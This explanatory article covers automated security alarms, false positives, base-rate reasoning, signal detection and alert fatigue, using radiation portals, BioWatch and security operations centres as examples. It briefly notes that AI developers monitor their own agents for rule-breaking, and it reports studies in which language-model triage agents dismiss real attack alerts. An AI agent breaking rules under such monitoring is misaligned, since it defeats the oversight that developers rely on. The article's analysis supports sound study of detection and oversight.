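# Automated alarms that escalate events as national security threats: false positives and alert fatigue

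## What an automated security alarm is and how it can fail

An automated security alarm is a message from a machine that an event may be a threat and needs someone's attention. In computer security the usual word is "alert".

Several kinds of system send such messages to people who can treat them as matters of national security. Satellites and radars detect missile launches. Monitoring software searches computer networks for signs of intrusion. Air samplers collect particles that may include germs released in a biological attack. Monitors at ports and border crossings measure radiation from lorries and travellers. Fence sensors detect people approaching nuclear plants and other guarded sites. Cameras with recognition software search public places for weapons or wanted people. Chatbot companies scan conversations for users who may be planning violence. AI developers monitor their own AI agents,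 programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, for signs of rule-breaking.

Real threats of these kinds are rare, so most of the alarms are false. People may act on a false alarm as if the threat were real, by detaining an innocent driver or, in the extreme case, preparing to retaliate against a country that has not attacked. After many false alarms, they may also ignore a true one.

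### From the sensor to the response

*Intrusion Detection Message Exchange Requirements* (Wood and Erlinger, 2007) defines terms for most of the parts of an alarm system. A sensor collects data and forwards events to an analyzer. The analyzer applies rules, called signatures, and sends an alert to a manager, the program that notifies a human operator. The operator then starts or recommends a response. Wood and Erlinger were writing about computer networks, but a radar station or a port has the same parts. One device often does several of these jobs.

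In an invented example, a lorry is leaving a container port with a load that its papers describe as ceramic tiles. At the gate it passes between the two pillars of a radiation portal monitor, the **sensor**, which counts the radiation coming off the container. Ceramics are naturally slightly radioactive, as are fertiliser and many building materials, so some reading is normal. Tiles usually produce a low, broad rise in the count as the container passes, but this count jumps near the back doors.

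The **detector** is the software that turns those counts into a yes or a no. It has to allow for background radiation, which dips whenever a lorry pulls in because the vehicle blocks some of it. Then it compares the result with a **threshold**, the score above which it raises an alarm. Someone chose that number, and a lower one would catch weaker sources but also stop more tiles. The international standards body, ISO (2025), gives guidance on alarm settings at radiation checkpoints that aims both to reduce nuisance alarms and to improve detection of real threats.

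When the lorry's reading crosses the threshold, an officer's screen shows the alarm, the count rate, a camera image of the vehicle and a **severity label**, "high". The label may only mean that the event would be grave if real, but it is easy to read it as "probably real". Wood and Erlinger's list of what an alert should contain has separate items for the impact of the event and the degree of confidence in it.

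An officer then checks the alarm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Detection at State Borders of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material* (2023), suggests five stages, the first of which is the alarm itself. At stage two the officer scans the lorry again, more thoroughly, because a faulty instrument can raise a false alarm. If the second scan finds nothing, the officer releases the lorry. In this example it finds the same peak. At stage three the officer checks that it is safe to continue. A reading above 100 microsieverts an hour, one metre from the object, points to a possible radiological emergency, though countries set their own limits. At stage four the officer identifies the radioactive substance with a hand-held instrument and compares the result with the cargo papers. At stage five the officer decides whether the cause is innocent. If it is, the officer records it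 and releases the lorry. If not, the officer notifies the authorities, who begin the response to what the IAEA calls a "nuclear security event".

The hand-held instrument gives an ambiguous result, so the officer asks for help. This is **escalation**: passing an alarm to people with more authority or, as here, more knowledge. Under the US programme *Secondary Reachback*, radiation physicists at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories help border officers assess what the monitors have detected. Suppose a physicist recognises from the data one pallet of heavily glazed tiles, whose glaze contains natural uranium and thorium, among plainer ones. The **action** is to let the lorry go. If the physicist had reached a different conclusion, the action would have been to secure the material, clear the area and call the police.

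The last stage is **feedback**. The port records the cause of the alarm, and if the same thing keeps happening, its managers may change the detector. PNNL (2016), the American laboratory that installed portal monitors for US customs after September 2001, described revising the settings on cargo monitors to cut alarms about harmless loads. In computer security, the change is often a suppression rule, an instruction that stops a detector from raising alarms of a given kind. Such rules can stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how suppressions that people add after false positives accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exception for glazed tiles would spare the officers a good deal of unnecessary work, but a smuggler who knew about it could use it to avoid detection.

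### The four outcomes

Comparing what the detector did with what was really there gives four possible outcomes.

| | A threat is present | No threat is present |
|---|---|---|
| **The detector raises an alarm** | True alarm | False alarm (false positive) |
| **The detector stays silent** | Miss (false negative) | Correct silence |

Normally, by far the most common outcome is that the alarm correctly stays silent, and nobody notices. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) explains that in network traffic, even a small error rate across a huge number of harmless events produces a huge number of false alarms.

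A threat can be missed by the detector or by the officer who responds to the alarm. Lead shielding around a stolen source might keep the count below the threshold, so that no alarm sounds. Or the alarm sounds, but an officer who has found only tiles all week waves the lorry through. The second case would count as a success in a test of the detector alone, even though the threat got through.

The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation and perhaps a missed delivery, whereas a missed attack can do far more damage. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) weighs the two errors unequally for this reason. The difference is an argument for tolerating many false alarms, but the argument is weaker because false alarms affect how people treat the true ones.

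The grid is also hard to apply in practice because it assumes that somebody eventually learns the truth. An officer who opens a container finds out what is inside. But if the officer releases it after a glance at the papers, the port records an innocent alarm, and if that judgment was wrong, the error may never be discovered.

### What people mean by "false positive"

The tile lorry doesn't fit neatly into the grid. The alarm was false because there was no threat, but the portal was working perfectly and there was an unusual amount of radiation at the back of the container.

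Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, found the same ambiguity when they interviewed people who work in security operations centres (SOCs), which monitor organisations' computer networks. The figure in the title is how one analyst described the alarms at their own centre. When the researchers asked what analysts meant by a false positive, they concluded that most of these alarms were what another interviewee called **benign triggers**, in which the activity matches the rule exactly but has a legitimate explanation. In one common example, a rule correctly flags outdated and vulnerable versions of the Java software, but the company has decided to keep them. In a false alarm in the narrow sense, the detector reports something that did not happen.

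Benign triggers and plain mistakes are sometimes hard to tell apart. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sells a piece of furniture whose name contains the words "drop table". Attackers use the same words as a command to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The alarm could count as a benign trigger, because the text matched the rule, or as a plain mistake, because nobody had sent a database command. Cloud Security Alliance's *Revisiting the Idea of the "False Positive"* argues that a rule that fires on harmless instances of the activity it targets is working as designed, and that the weak point is the hypothesis that the activity indicates an attack. That seems right for the furniture and the tiles, but it is less help to the person who has to deal with the alarm.

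Some alarms are correct but need no action. If someone on the internet tries a list of common passwords on a server and fails to get in, the alarm has detected a real attack, but the analyst has nothing to do except close it. Kruegel and Robertson (2004), in *Alert Verification*, separated alerts about failed attacks from alerts unrelated to malicious activity. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, put failed attacks in their own category, "attack attempts", and reserve "true attacks" for those in which the attacker got in or did damage.

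Outside computer security, the same distinctions exist under other names. The IAEA calls an alarm "false" if no radioactive material caused it, and "innocent" if the material was under proper control or exempt from control. Its *Webinar on Overview of Approaches for Management of Nuisance Alarms* (2021) instead used "nuisance alarm" for alarms caused by harmless cargo. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draft guide *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023) also uses "nuisance alarm", for an alarm with an identified cause that poses no threat. An older NRC glossary adds the condition that the system was designed to detect the kind of change that triggered the alarm.

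| What caused the alarm | Computer networks | Radiation checks at borders | Fences at nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault, or a misreading of something unrelated | False positive, false alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
| Something harmless that the detector is built to pick up | Benign trigger | Innocent alarm, nuisance alarm | Nuisance alarm |
| A hostile act that failed | Attack attempt | Nuclear security event | Actual alarm |
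| A hostile act that is succeeding | True attack | Nuclear security event | Actual alarm |

The NRC defines a false alarm as one "without an apparent cause", so the count depends on how well people look for a cause. An alarm set off by a rabbit at the fence is a nuisance alarm if the camera catches the rabbit, but it is logged as a false alarm if the rabbit leaves before anyone checks.

A published rate of "false positives" may therefore include detector errors, benign triggers and failed attacks in any proportion, and two such rates are comparable only if their authors sorted the alarms in the same way. Combining these alarms also makes it unclear how to reduce them, because each kind needs a different response. A technician can repair a faulty sensor. The portal already measures the tiles correctly, so the officer needs context, such as reliable cargo papers. The detector that flagged the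 password guesser needs no correction. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that vendors and researchers cannot properly judge a security tool until they make these distinctions.

### What the words "national security threat" change

Customs would have handled the odd reading alone if it had suggested undeclared cigarettes, but a suspicion of nuclear smuggling brings in other authorities. The IAEA lists the nuclear regulator, the police, border agencies and the intelligence services among those that may share responsibility for detection, and it expects states to exchange information with each other and with international organisations. The physicist on the telephone can ask what the glaze is made of, but a minister may receive only a one-line summary.

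Treating an alarm as a national security matter also changes what responders can do. The IAEA advises that border officers have the power to stop, search and detain people and to seize goods and vehicles, and that states make the unauthorised possession or transport of nuclear material a crime. It also advises keeping records of detector maintenance, because prosecutors might need them as evidence. At a nuclear site, the NRC's sequence is to recognise the alarm, assess it, start a response, and engage or neutralise the threat, so a mistake can get someone shot. By contrast, an analyst at a firm that monitors other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that the firm could notify its customers but had no authority to shut down their communications, so a mistake there wastes the customer's time.

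There is good reason to keep details of alarm systems secret, since an intruder who knows where a sensor's detection zone ends can walk around it. The NRC publishes its guide to perimeter alarms but withholds the companion guides on the threats that sites must plan for. But secrecy also hides facts that would help analysts recognize a false alarm. Analysts need a network diagram to judge whether an alarm makes sense, and one analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that some customers' diagrams are classified, so analysts never see them.

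Finally, the alarms differ greatly in how much time they leave people to respond. Port staff can park the lorry in a holding area while the physicist considers the alarm. At a nuclear plant, the time depends on how fast an intruder can run, and the NRC wants the alarm early enough for guards to complete all their steps. Staff who receive a missile warning can't hold the missile in place while they assess the alarm.

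The timing of the threat label therefore matters. In the IAEA's sequence, a person declares a nuclear security event only after the second scan and the identification of the material. Software that labels its own output "critical threat" reverses this order, so everyone who handles the alarm afterwards sees the label before anyone has checked the reading. People who doubt the alarm may still pass it on. Several of the analysts in *99% False Positives* worked for outside monitoring firms and described pressure to pass on every suspicious alarm, for fear of fines or of looking incompetent.

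### Alert fatigue

**Alert fatigue** is a weaker or slower response to alarms after many earlier ones needed no action. At the port, the officer might take longer to get up from the desk, skip the second scan, or close the alarm without looking at the image. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* attributes alert fatigue to alert volume, frequent false alarms and time pressure, which together wear down analysts' attention and make their decisions less consistent. The cry-wolf effect is the part of alert fatigue that comes from earlier alarms having been false, regardless of how many there were.

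Alert fatigue also differs from the loss of attention that sets in when someone watches a quiet scene. That loss of attention is one reason to install sensors, and it is why the NRC recommends them over constant human watching of gates and culverts. Sensors solve this problem but can cause alert fatigue if they raise too many alarms.

It probably matters little for fatigue whether the earlier alarms were errors, benign triggers or failed attacks. An officer who has opened one container of tiles after another has done the work each time and had nothing to show for it. The word "fatigue" is slightly misleading, since part of the change in the officer's behavior comes from a reasonable inference. If nearly every alarm at this gate has been caused by tiles, the next one probably will be too, and an officer who hurries the inspection will usually be right. But a stolen source hidden among the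 tiles would set off the same alarm, and the officer would hurry that inspection too.

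## How detectors score events, and why most alarms about rare threats are false

The share of alarms that are false depends on how well the detector's scores separate threats from harmless events, how high a score must be to trigger an alarm, and how rare the threats are. For national security threats, rarity usually matters most.

### How four kinds of detector reach a score

A signature detector checks each event against a list of patterns that people wrote in advance. When a program starts on a laptop, for example, the detector compares details such as the program's name and the command that launched it with each pattern. A match scores one and anything else scores zero, unless the author of the rule has assigned a more finely graded score. The author also decides how general the pattern should be. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, points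 out that a more general pattern catches more variations of an attack but also raises more false alarms. An attack for which nobody has written a pattern may go unnoticed.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared several kinds of detector on a simulated company with 200 employees, about 415,000 logged events a day and 26 types of attack. A set of 29 signatures found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Each signature checked one event at a time, and a single event rarely shows whether an administrator or an intruder typed a command.

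An anomaly detector builds a profile of each person, device or service from a period of ordinary activity, so it needs no list of attacks. An accountant's profile might record which machines she logs in to, at what hours, and how much data she reads. The detector then scores new activity by its distance from the profile. If the accountant reads an average of 200 megabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 50, a day of 600 megabytes is eight standard deviations above that. She might be stealing data, or doing extra work at the end of the financial year. Anomaly detectors can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but they also flag harmless activity, because people often do unusual things for good reasons. A patient attacker can also shift the profile by misbehaving only a little at first. In Canale's simulation, a detector using profiles of this kind found 56% of the attacks and raised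 317 false alarms a day. A detector that flagged unusual sequences of events found about as many attacks but raised 14,000 false alarms a day.

To train a classifier, engineers collect thousands of programs labelled malicious or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its output is close to 1 for the malicious ones and close to 0 for the harmless ones. A new program then gets a score between 0 and 1. The score looks like a probability, but it is reliable only if the new program resembles the examples.

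Canale tested this with MalConv, a classifier that reads a program's raw bytes, on a collection of 184,103 Windows files. On programs built with familiar software tools, it caught 99.9% of the malware and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless files. Canale then trained MalConv without any of the harmless programs built with one common set of Microsoft tools, and tested it on those programs. It gave 18% of them a score above 0.999, and no threshold that kept false positives to 1% or less caught any malware. A simpler classifier that used structural features of the files did almost as well without those programs in its training data as with them. So not every classifier has this problem, but a developer who skipped that test would not have known about it.

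Language models are too slow and expensive to read every event, so they usually examine alarms that another detector has raised. A model may be able to use context that a signature ignores, such as the fact that the person running an odd command is the engineer on call. Canale gave the model an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background about the people and machines involved. The model returned a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of the events it relied on. If the verdict was "benign" and the confidence was at least 0.7, the software closed the alert. This removed 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed every alert on 31–44% of the attacks that reached the model.

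Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found a likely reason for some of these mistakes. They tested five standard ways of organising language-model agents' work on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack exercise, and let the agents search the network's logs. All five missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that came from the attack. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity returned nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, even though an empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing.

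### Overlapping scores

With any scoring method, some harmless events score high and some threats score low. Signal detection theory, which engineers worked out by the mid-1950s for radar and other electronic signals, treats the scores for threats and for harmless events as two overlapping distributions.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high eye pressure, to show why a cutoff score produces errors. In its illustration, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who treats everyone at 30 or above will treat some healthy people and send some sick ones home. Moving the cutoff reduces one of these errors and increases the other. *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), from CREATE, a research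 centre at the University of Southern California, says the scores used to pick out air passengers for extra screening will also overlap for dangerous and harmless people, however accurate the algorithm is.

The **sensitivity** of a detector, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average score of threats and the average score of harmless events, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the score does not help tell threats from harmless events. The larger d′ is, the less the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity depends on the detector and its data, so moving the threshold cannot improve it.

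A **ROC curve** (for "receiver operating characteristic") shows how one detector performs at every threshold. The vertical axis is the share of threats it catches, and the horizontal axis is the share of harmless events it flags. A very strict threshold puts the detector at the bottom left, where it flags almost nothing. Relaxing the threshold moves it up and to the right. A more sensitive detector has a higher curve, and the area under the curve is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

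Swets and colleagues give an example from breast cancer screening. If radiologists follow up every woman whose estimated chance of cancer is above 5%, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a cut-off of 2%, they might catch 95 and falsely alarm 50. Two equally accurate radiologists could choose these different cut-offs only because they disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable.

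Now take a detector that catches 99% of threats and flags 0.1% of harmless events. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, its d′ is about 5.4, which is extraordinarily good. The better of two tools for predicting violence by psychiatric patients that Swets and colleagues describe has an area of 0.82, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.3. Suppose the detector monitors 10 million events a day, one of which is a threat. Moving its threshold gives these results:

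| Harmless events flagged | False alarms a day | Chance of catching the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 96% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 88% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 75% |

Cutting false alarms from 10,000 a day to 10 means missing about a quarter of the threats. The table probably overstates the detector's performance, because real scores rarely follow a bell curve that far from the average. A detector that gave unfamiliar harmless programs near-maximum scores, as MalConv did, would perform much worse than every row shows.

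### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on how likely a threat is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the base rate, the share of all events that are threats. Before the score is known, the odds that an event is a threat are p to (1 − p). The score multiplies those odds by the **likelihood ratio**, which is the chance of seeing that score from a threat divided by the chance of seeing it from a harmless event. In the glaucoma illustration, a pressure of 30 is about twice as common in diseased eyes as in healthy ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 2.

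An alarm is worth raising if the updated odds of a threat, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives the rule:

flag the event when likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived a general version in 1954, which Swets and colleagues reproduce. It also counts the benefits of correct decisions.

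With one threat in 10 million events, the first bracket is about 10 million. If the two mistakes cost the same, the detector should flag only events whose scores are 10 million times more typical of a threat than of harmless activity, and it would hardly ever raise an alarm. But if a false alarm costs $15 of staff time and a miss costs $150 million, the second bracket is one ten-millionth and the two brackets cancel out. The detector should then flag anything that looks even slightly more like a threat than like harmless activity. The detector in the table would raise about 34,000 false alarms a day, costing roughly half a million dollars, to catch one threat that would have cost $150 million. A nuclear explosion or the release of a deadly germ would do far more than $150 million of damage. On this reasoning, an agency that gets 10,000 false alarms a day may have set its threshold too high.

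The rule's weakness is that it gives every false alarm the same weight, as if staff would give the last of the 34,000 as much attention as the first. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 8,500 staff hours a day. If the agency doesn't have those hours, or its staff stop believing the alarms, the detector may flag a real threat and nobody will act on it. An agency should therefore include in that weight the effect of false alarms on the response to true ones. This raises the best threshold, but the formula can't be used to calculate by how much.

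Staff time is also a poor measure of the harm when a false alarm is about a person. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined the use of lie detectors to screen employees of security agencies. It lists harms including stalled careers, lost civil liberties, low morale, and damage to national security when good people leave or never apply. A "suspicious" threshold catches most spies but also flags many innocent employees. A "friendly" threshold flags almost nobody and may deter some spies, but it misses most of them. Several agencies appeared to use friendly thresholds. The Council argues that elected officials or their appointees should choose the threshold, since the choice rests on value judgments. An agency that keeps a vendor's default setting leaves that choice to the vendor.

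### Why most alarms are false

**Precision** is the share of alarms that are real, and it follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a detector catches a share d of threats and flags a share f of harmless events. Out of all events, p × d are threats that set off the alarm and (1 − p) × f are harmless events that set it off. So:

precision = (p × d) / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

The detector described earlier, with 99% detection and a 0.1% false positive rate, monitors 10 million events a day, one of which is a real threat. It raises about 10,000 false alarms a day and, on average, 0.99 true ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is roughly one in 10,100. Reviewing the false alarms at 15 minutes each takes 2,500 staff hours a day, the work of more than 300 people on eight-hour shifts. Improving detection to 100% would barely change these figures. For half of the alarms to be real, the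 false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10 million.

A detector with 99% detection and 0.1% false positives can still produce mostly false alarms if the threat is rare enough. Many people who hear those figures expect nearly every alarm to be real, because they consider the quality of the detector and forget how rare the threat is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson applied this argument to computer networks in 2000. His example was a small site with a couple of dozen users that records a million log entries a day. Two attacks a day affect ten entries each, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or one in 50,000. If a detector catches every attack and has a false positive rate of one in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of attacks at the same false positive rate, the share of real alarms falls to 58%, a small drop for a large loss in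 detection. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that no one would care when the alarm went off.

Axelsson then compared these requirements with published test results. The anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detector came close to what he required, though only on simulated traffic. He also had to assume how many false alarms people would tolerate. He found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on research in power stations and factories, which suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in an alarm that was false half the time.

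The number of false alarms depends heavily on what counts as one event. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* repeated Axelsson's exercise for single packets, the small units in which data travel across a network. It used a published figure of 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, which gave about 442,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can handle 12 an hour, each shift needs about 37,000 analysts. A monitoring centre would normally group packets into connections before judging them, which would produce far fewer false alarms. The staffing figure is therefore a good argument against examining packets one by one, but a poor estimate of how many analysts a centre needs.

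Real networks show the same imbalance. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large centre, where about 0.01% of daily alerts came from true attacks.

The same test can be useful or nearly useless depending on who takes it. The National Research Council considered a lie detector test that catches half of all liars. Among criminal suspects who are 50% likely to be guilty, 81% of those who fail it are guilty. In a workforce where one person in 1,000 is a spy, 0.4% of those who fail it are spies. Even a much better test, set to catch 80% of spies in that workforce, would flag about 200 innocent employees for each spy it caught. Across the tests that the Council compared, this ratio depended more on the base rate, which is the share of guilty people in the group tested, than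 on either the test's accuracy or its threshold. An alarm about a lorry that informants have already named is therefore much more likely to be correct than an identical alarm from routine screening.

Published figures often don't show how many alarms are false. Accuracy, the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly, is especially misleading. The detector in the worked example is 99.9% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99999% accurate. The phrase "false alarm rate" is ambiguous. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux* found that some researchers use it for the share of harmless events that set off alarms, some for the share of alarms that are false, and some for the share of attacks that the detector misses. By those definitions, the detector in the example has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 99.99% or 1%, respectively.

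### What a second check adds

Suppose every alarm now goes through a second check, which passes 99% of real alarms and 1% of false ones. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, 100 of the 10,000 false alarms remain, and they take 25 staff hours a day instead of 2,500. The chance of catching the threat falls from 99% to 98%, because either check can miss it, and about one alarm in 103 is now real. A third check of the same quality would leave about one false alarm a day, and roughly half of all alarms would be real. The saving assumes that the extra checks take little staff time, since the second one has to process all 10,000 alarms.

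The assumption of independence is doing most of the work. At the port, the officer's second scan can reveal that the portal was faulty, but tiles are radioactive on the second scan too. Suppose some of the false alarms have a cause that fools both checks every time, while the rest pass the second check 1% of the time as before:

| False alarms with a shared cause | False alarms left | Staff hours a day | Real alarms |
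|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 25 | 1 in 103 |
| 1% | 199 | 50 | 1 in 204 |
| 5% | 595 | 149 | 1 in 608 |
| 20% | 2,080 | 520 | 1 in 2,123 |

If one false alarm in a hundred has a shared cause that also triggers the second check, the number of false alarms left after that check doubles. If one in five does, the second check reduces false alarms by a factor of about five instead of a hundred. Making the second check stricter on the other alarms would then barely help, because nearly all the remaining false alarms come from the shared cause.

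Swets and colleagues write that a piece of evidence should count only to the extent that it is independent of the rest, because counting the same information twice doubles its apparent weight. A useful second check therefore uses different information from the first. The cargo papers at the port can serve as such a check because they don't depend on radiation. For the same reason, early-warning centres look for missile launches with both satellites and radars.

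Tsegai and colleagues tested five approaches to handling alerts with language models. In one, the agent reviewed its own decision with all its earlier reasoning still in view, which corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors. In another, the agent checked its work by writing and answering questions, which corrected 25 decisions and made 132 right ones wrong. The researchers then built a system of three agents running on the same underlying model. One commits to a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third judges between them and demands stronger evidence before closing an alert. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and, going by the published rates, escalated only about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless ones.

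Those rates are close to the second check's in the worked example, but they come from an easier problem. Attacks made up 18% of the sample, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning against websites. An agent that judges one of those alerts correctly will probably judge most of the others correctly, so the alerts amount to far fewer than 225 independent tests. The three agents also share a model, so they could all miss a type of attack that the model doesn't recognise.

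Combining weak signals from different sources can also work without a language model. One of Canale's systems added up signals about the same person or device from several parts of the network, gave less weight to rules that fired often, and used rules already adjusted for the site's usual exceptions. It found 63% of the attacks with 11 false alarms a day, compared with 73% and 4,640 for the signatures alone. A version that also added part of each total to the totals of linked people and devices found 71% with 19 false alarms a day.

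### Why detection rates are hard to measure

An agency can rarely know its detector's true detection rate, which the worked example assumed to be 99%. It can estimate the false positive rate quickly, because a single day supplies millions of harmless events, but it needs real threats to measure detection. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 99% of threats, testers need to run it on about 300 real threats without a single miss. If it has been tested on only ten and caught them all, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74% at the same confidence level.

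Even those counts assume that someone knows about every threat. If an agency learns of attacks mainly through its own alarms, its records will show that the alarms caught nearly all of them. Swets and colleagues describe this problem in medicine, where a scan looks more accurate than it is if doctors use it to decide who was ill. They also warn that the cases doctors can confirm tend to be the easy ones, and the attacks an agency confirms may likewise be the clumsier ones.

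BioWatch, the American network of air samplers used to detect germs released in an attack, is an extreme case. The public radio station WRVO (2015) reported a government count of 149 false positives between 2003 and 2014. The Los Angeles Times (2015) noted in *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* that there had been no attacks in the system's history, so real attacks had provided no evidence about how often BioWatch would miss one.

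Officials can't test BioWatch by releasing live anthrax in a city. *Biosurveillance* (2015), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the tests they ran instead. One laboratory tested the whole system in a sealed chamber, using killed versions of four of the five germs the system is meant to detect. The chamber lacked the dust and other material in city air that might interfere with detection, and the test did not check whether a sample decays during the 24 hours it can spend on a filter. Another laboratory used a harmless stand-in for anthrax and synthetic particles to measure how well the samplers trap particles. A third tested the genetic analysis on purified DNA, without air sampling. In an outdoor trial, the system detected a harmless stand-in, but the testers did not vary the concentration systematically, so the trial couldn't show the smallest release the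 system would detect.

The Department of Homeland Security, which runs BioWatch, relied on computer simulations to link these results to its claim that the system could detect an attack large enough to make 10,000 people ill. GAO found that none of the simulations tested that claim. Some modelled imaginary detectors in ideal locations. Others, which officials used to decide where to put the samplers, covered only one germ and used a measurement taken in 2004 on a somewhat different system. The department replied, correctly, that any complex technical system involves uncertainty, but GAO was asking it to calculate how much.

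Planted test events are still useful. BioWatch laboratories regularly receive filters with killed germs added, and a laboratory that misses the germs has a fault it can fix. Finding them is less informative, because it shows only that the laboratory can detect that germ at that concentration.

Simulated computer networks allow many more tests, but the simulated activity may not be realistic. Axelsson discussed a large trial for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which signature detectors were much worse at detecting new attacks, while their false alarm rates hardly changed. He suspected that the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic, so there was no new harmless traffic to set off false alarms.

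Canale's simulation has a similar weakness, since its employees behave far more alike than real ones, although the detectors ranked the same when Canale made the employees' behavior more varied. Such simulations are good for comparing detectors on identical events, but they don't reliably predict performance elsewhere. A complete system with a language model at the end found 61% of the simulated attacks at about six false alarms a day. It found 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning. Canale also ran several of the detection methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had staged attacks. The methods found the testers' activity only once within a limit of ten false alarms a day.

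Test sets for language models often contain a far higher share of attacks than real alert queues do. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave several models 100 alerts, half of them real. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) flagged all 50 real alerts and 4 of the 50 harmless ones, so 93% of the alerts it flagged were real. At the same error rates, it would flag about 800 harmless alerts along with the one real attack in a queue of 10,000.

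## How operators respond when alarms are often false

Someone still has to find the one attack among the 800 harmless alerts. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people respond to alarms that are usually false, mostly by having students operate simulated controls.

Early research on false alarms measured fear. Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again while he recorded their heart rate and other bodily signs of fear. The second threat usually frightened them less. In *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984), he argued that each cancelled warning makes the next one less credible. But people can be less afraid and still do their jobs, so later experiments measured what people did.

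### Probability matching

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding manual task and interrupted it with cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called **probability matching**. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none.

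Probability matching means answering alarms at the rate they turn out to be real. It is an odd strategy when nothing distinguishes real alarms from false ones, because it is never the best choice. Suppose one alarm in four is real. Someone who ignores every alarm makes the right decision 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time. If missing a real threat would be a disaster, the best strategy is to answer every alarm.

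Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that matching can also be partly an artifact of averaging. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a control station, where a red or green light showed whether an automatic monitor judged the product faulty. The students could send a container back for rework or let it pass, and meanwhile they earned points for mental arithmetic. In every group the monitor caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The experimenters varied only how many containers were faulty, so alarm precision was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% in the five groups. The students practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then the experimenters told them the true figures.

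In the second half of the experiment, students whose alarms were right 10% of the time answered about 16% of them, while those in the 70% and 90% groups answered almost all. On average, the lower groups appeared to match their response rate to how often the alarms were right, but individual students varied widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

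When fewer than half of the alarms were correct, the students who ignored them made a sensible choice. The scoring penalized misses and false alarms equally, and the students had no way to check an alarm, so ignoring every alarm earned the most points. It also left more time for arithmetic. Ignoring alarms would be reckless for operators at a missile-warning desk.

People may also respond to alarms more slowly before they start ignoring them. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people responded when different shares of the warnings were true. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, most responses were immediate when at least 39% of the warnings were true, and slow when only 25% were.

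### What changes when people can check an alarm

In real life, a guard can usually check an alarm by looking at a camera, and an analyst can search the logs. Manzey and colleagues repeated their experiment with 80 new students, who this time could open a menu to inspect a container before deciding. The inspection always gave the right answer, but it took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic task.

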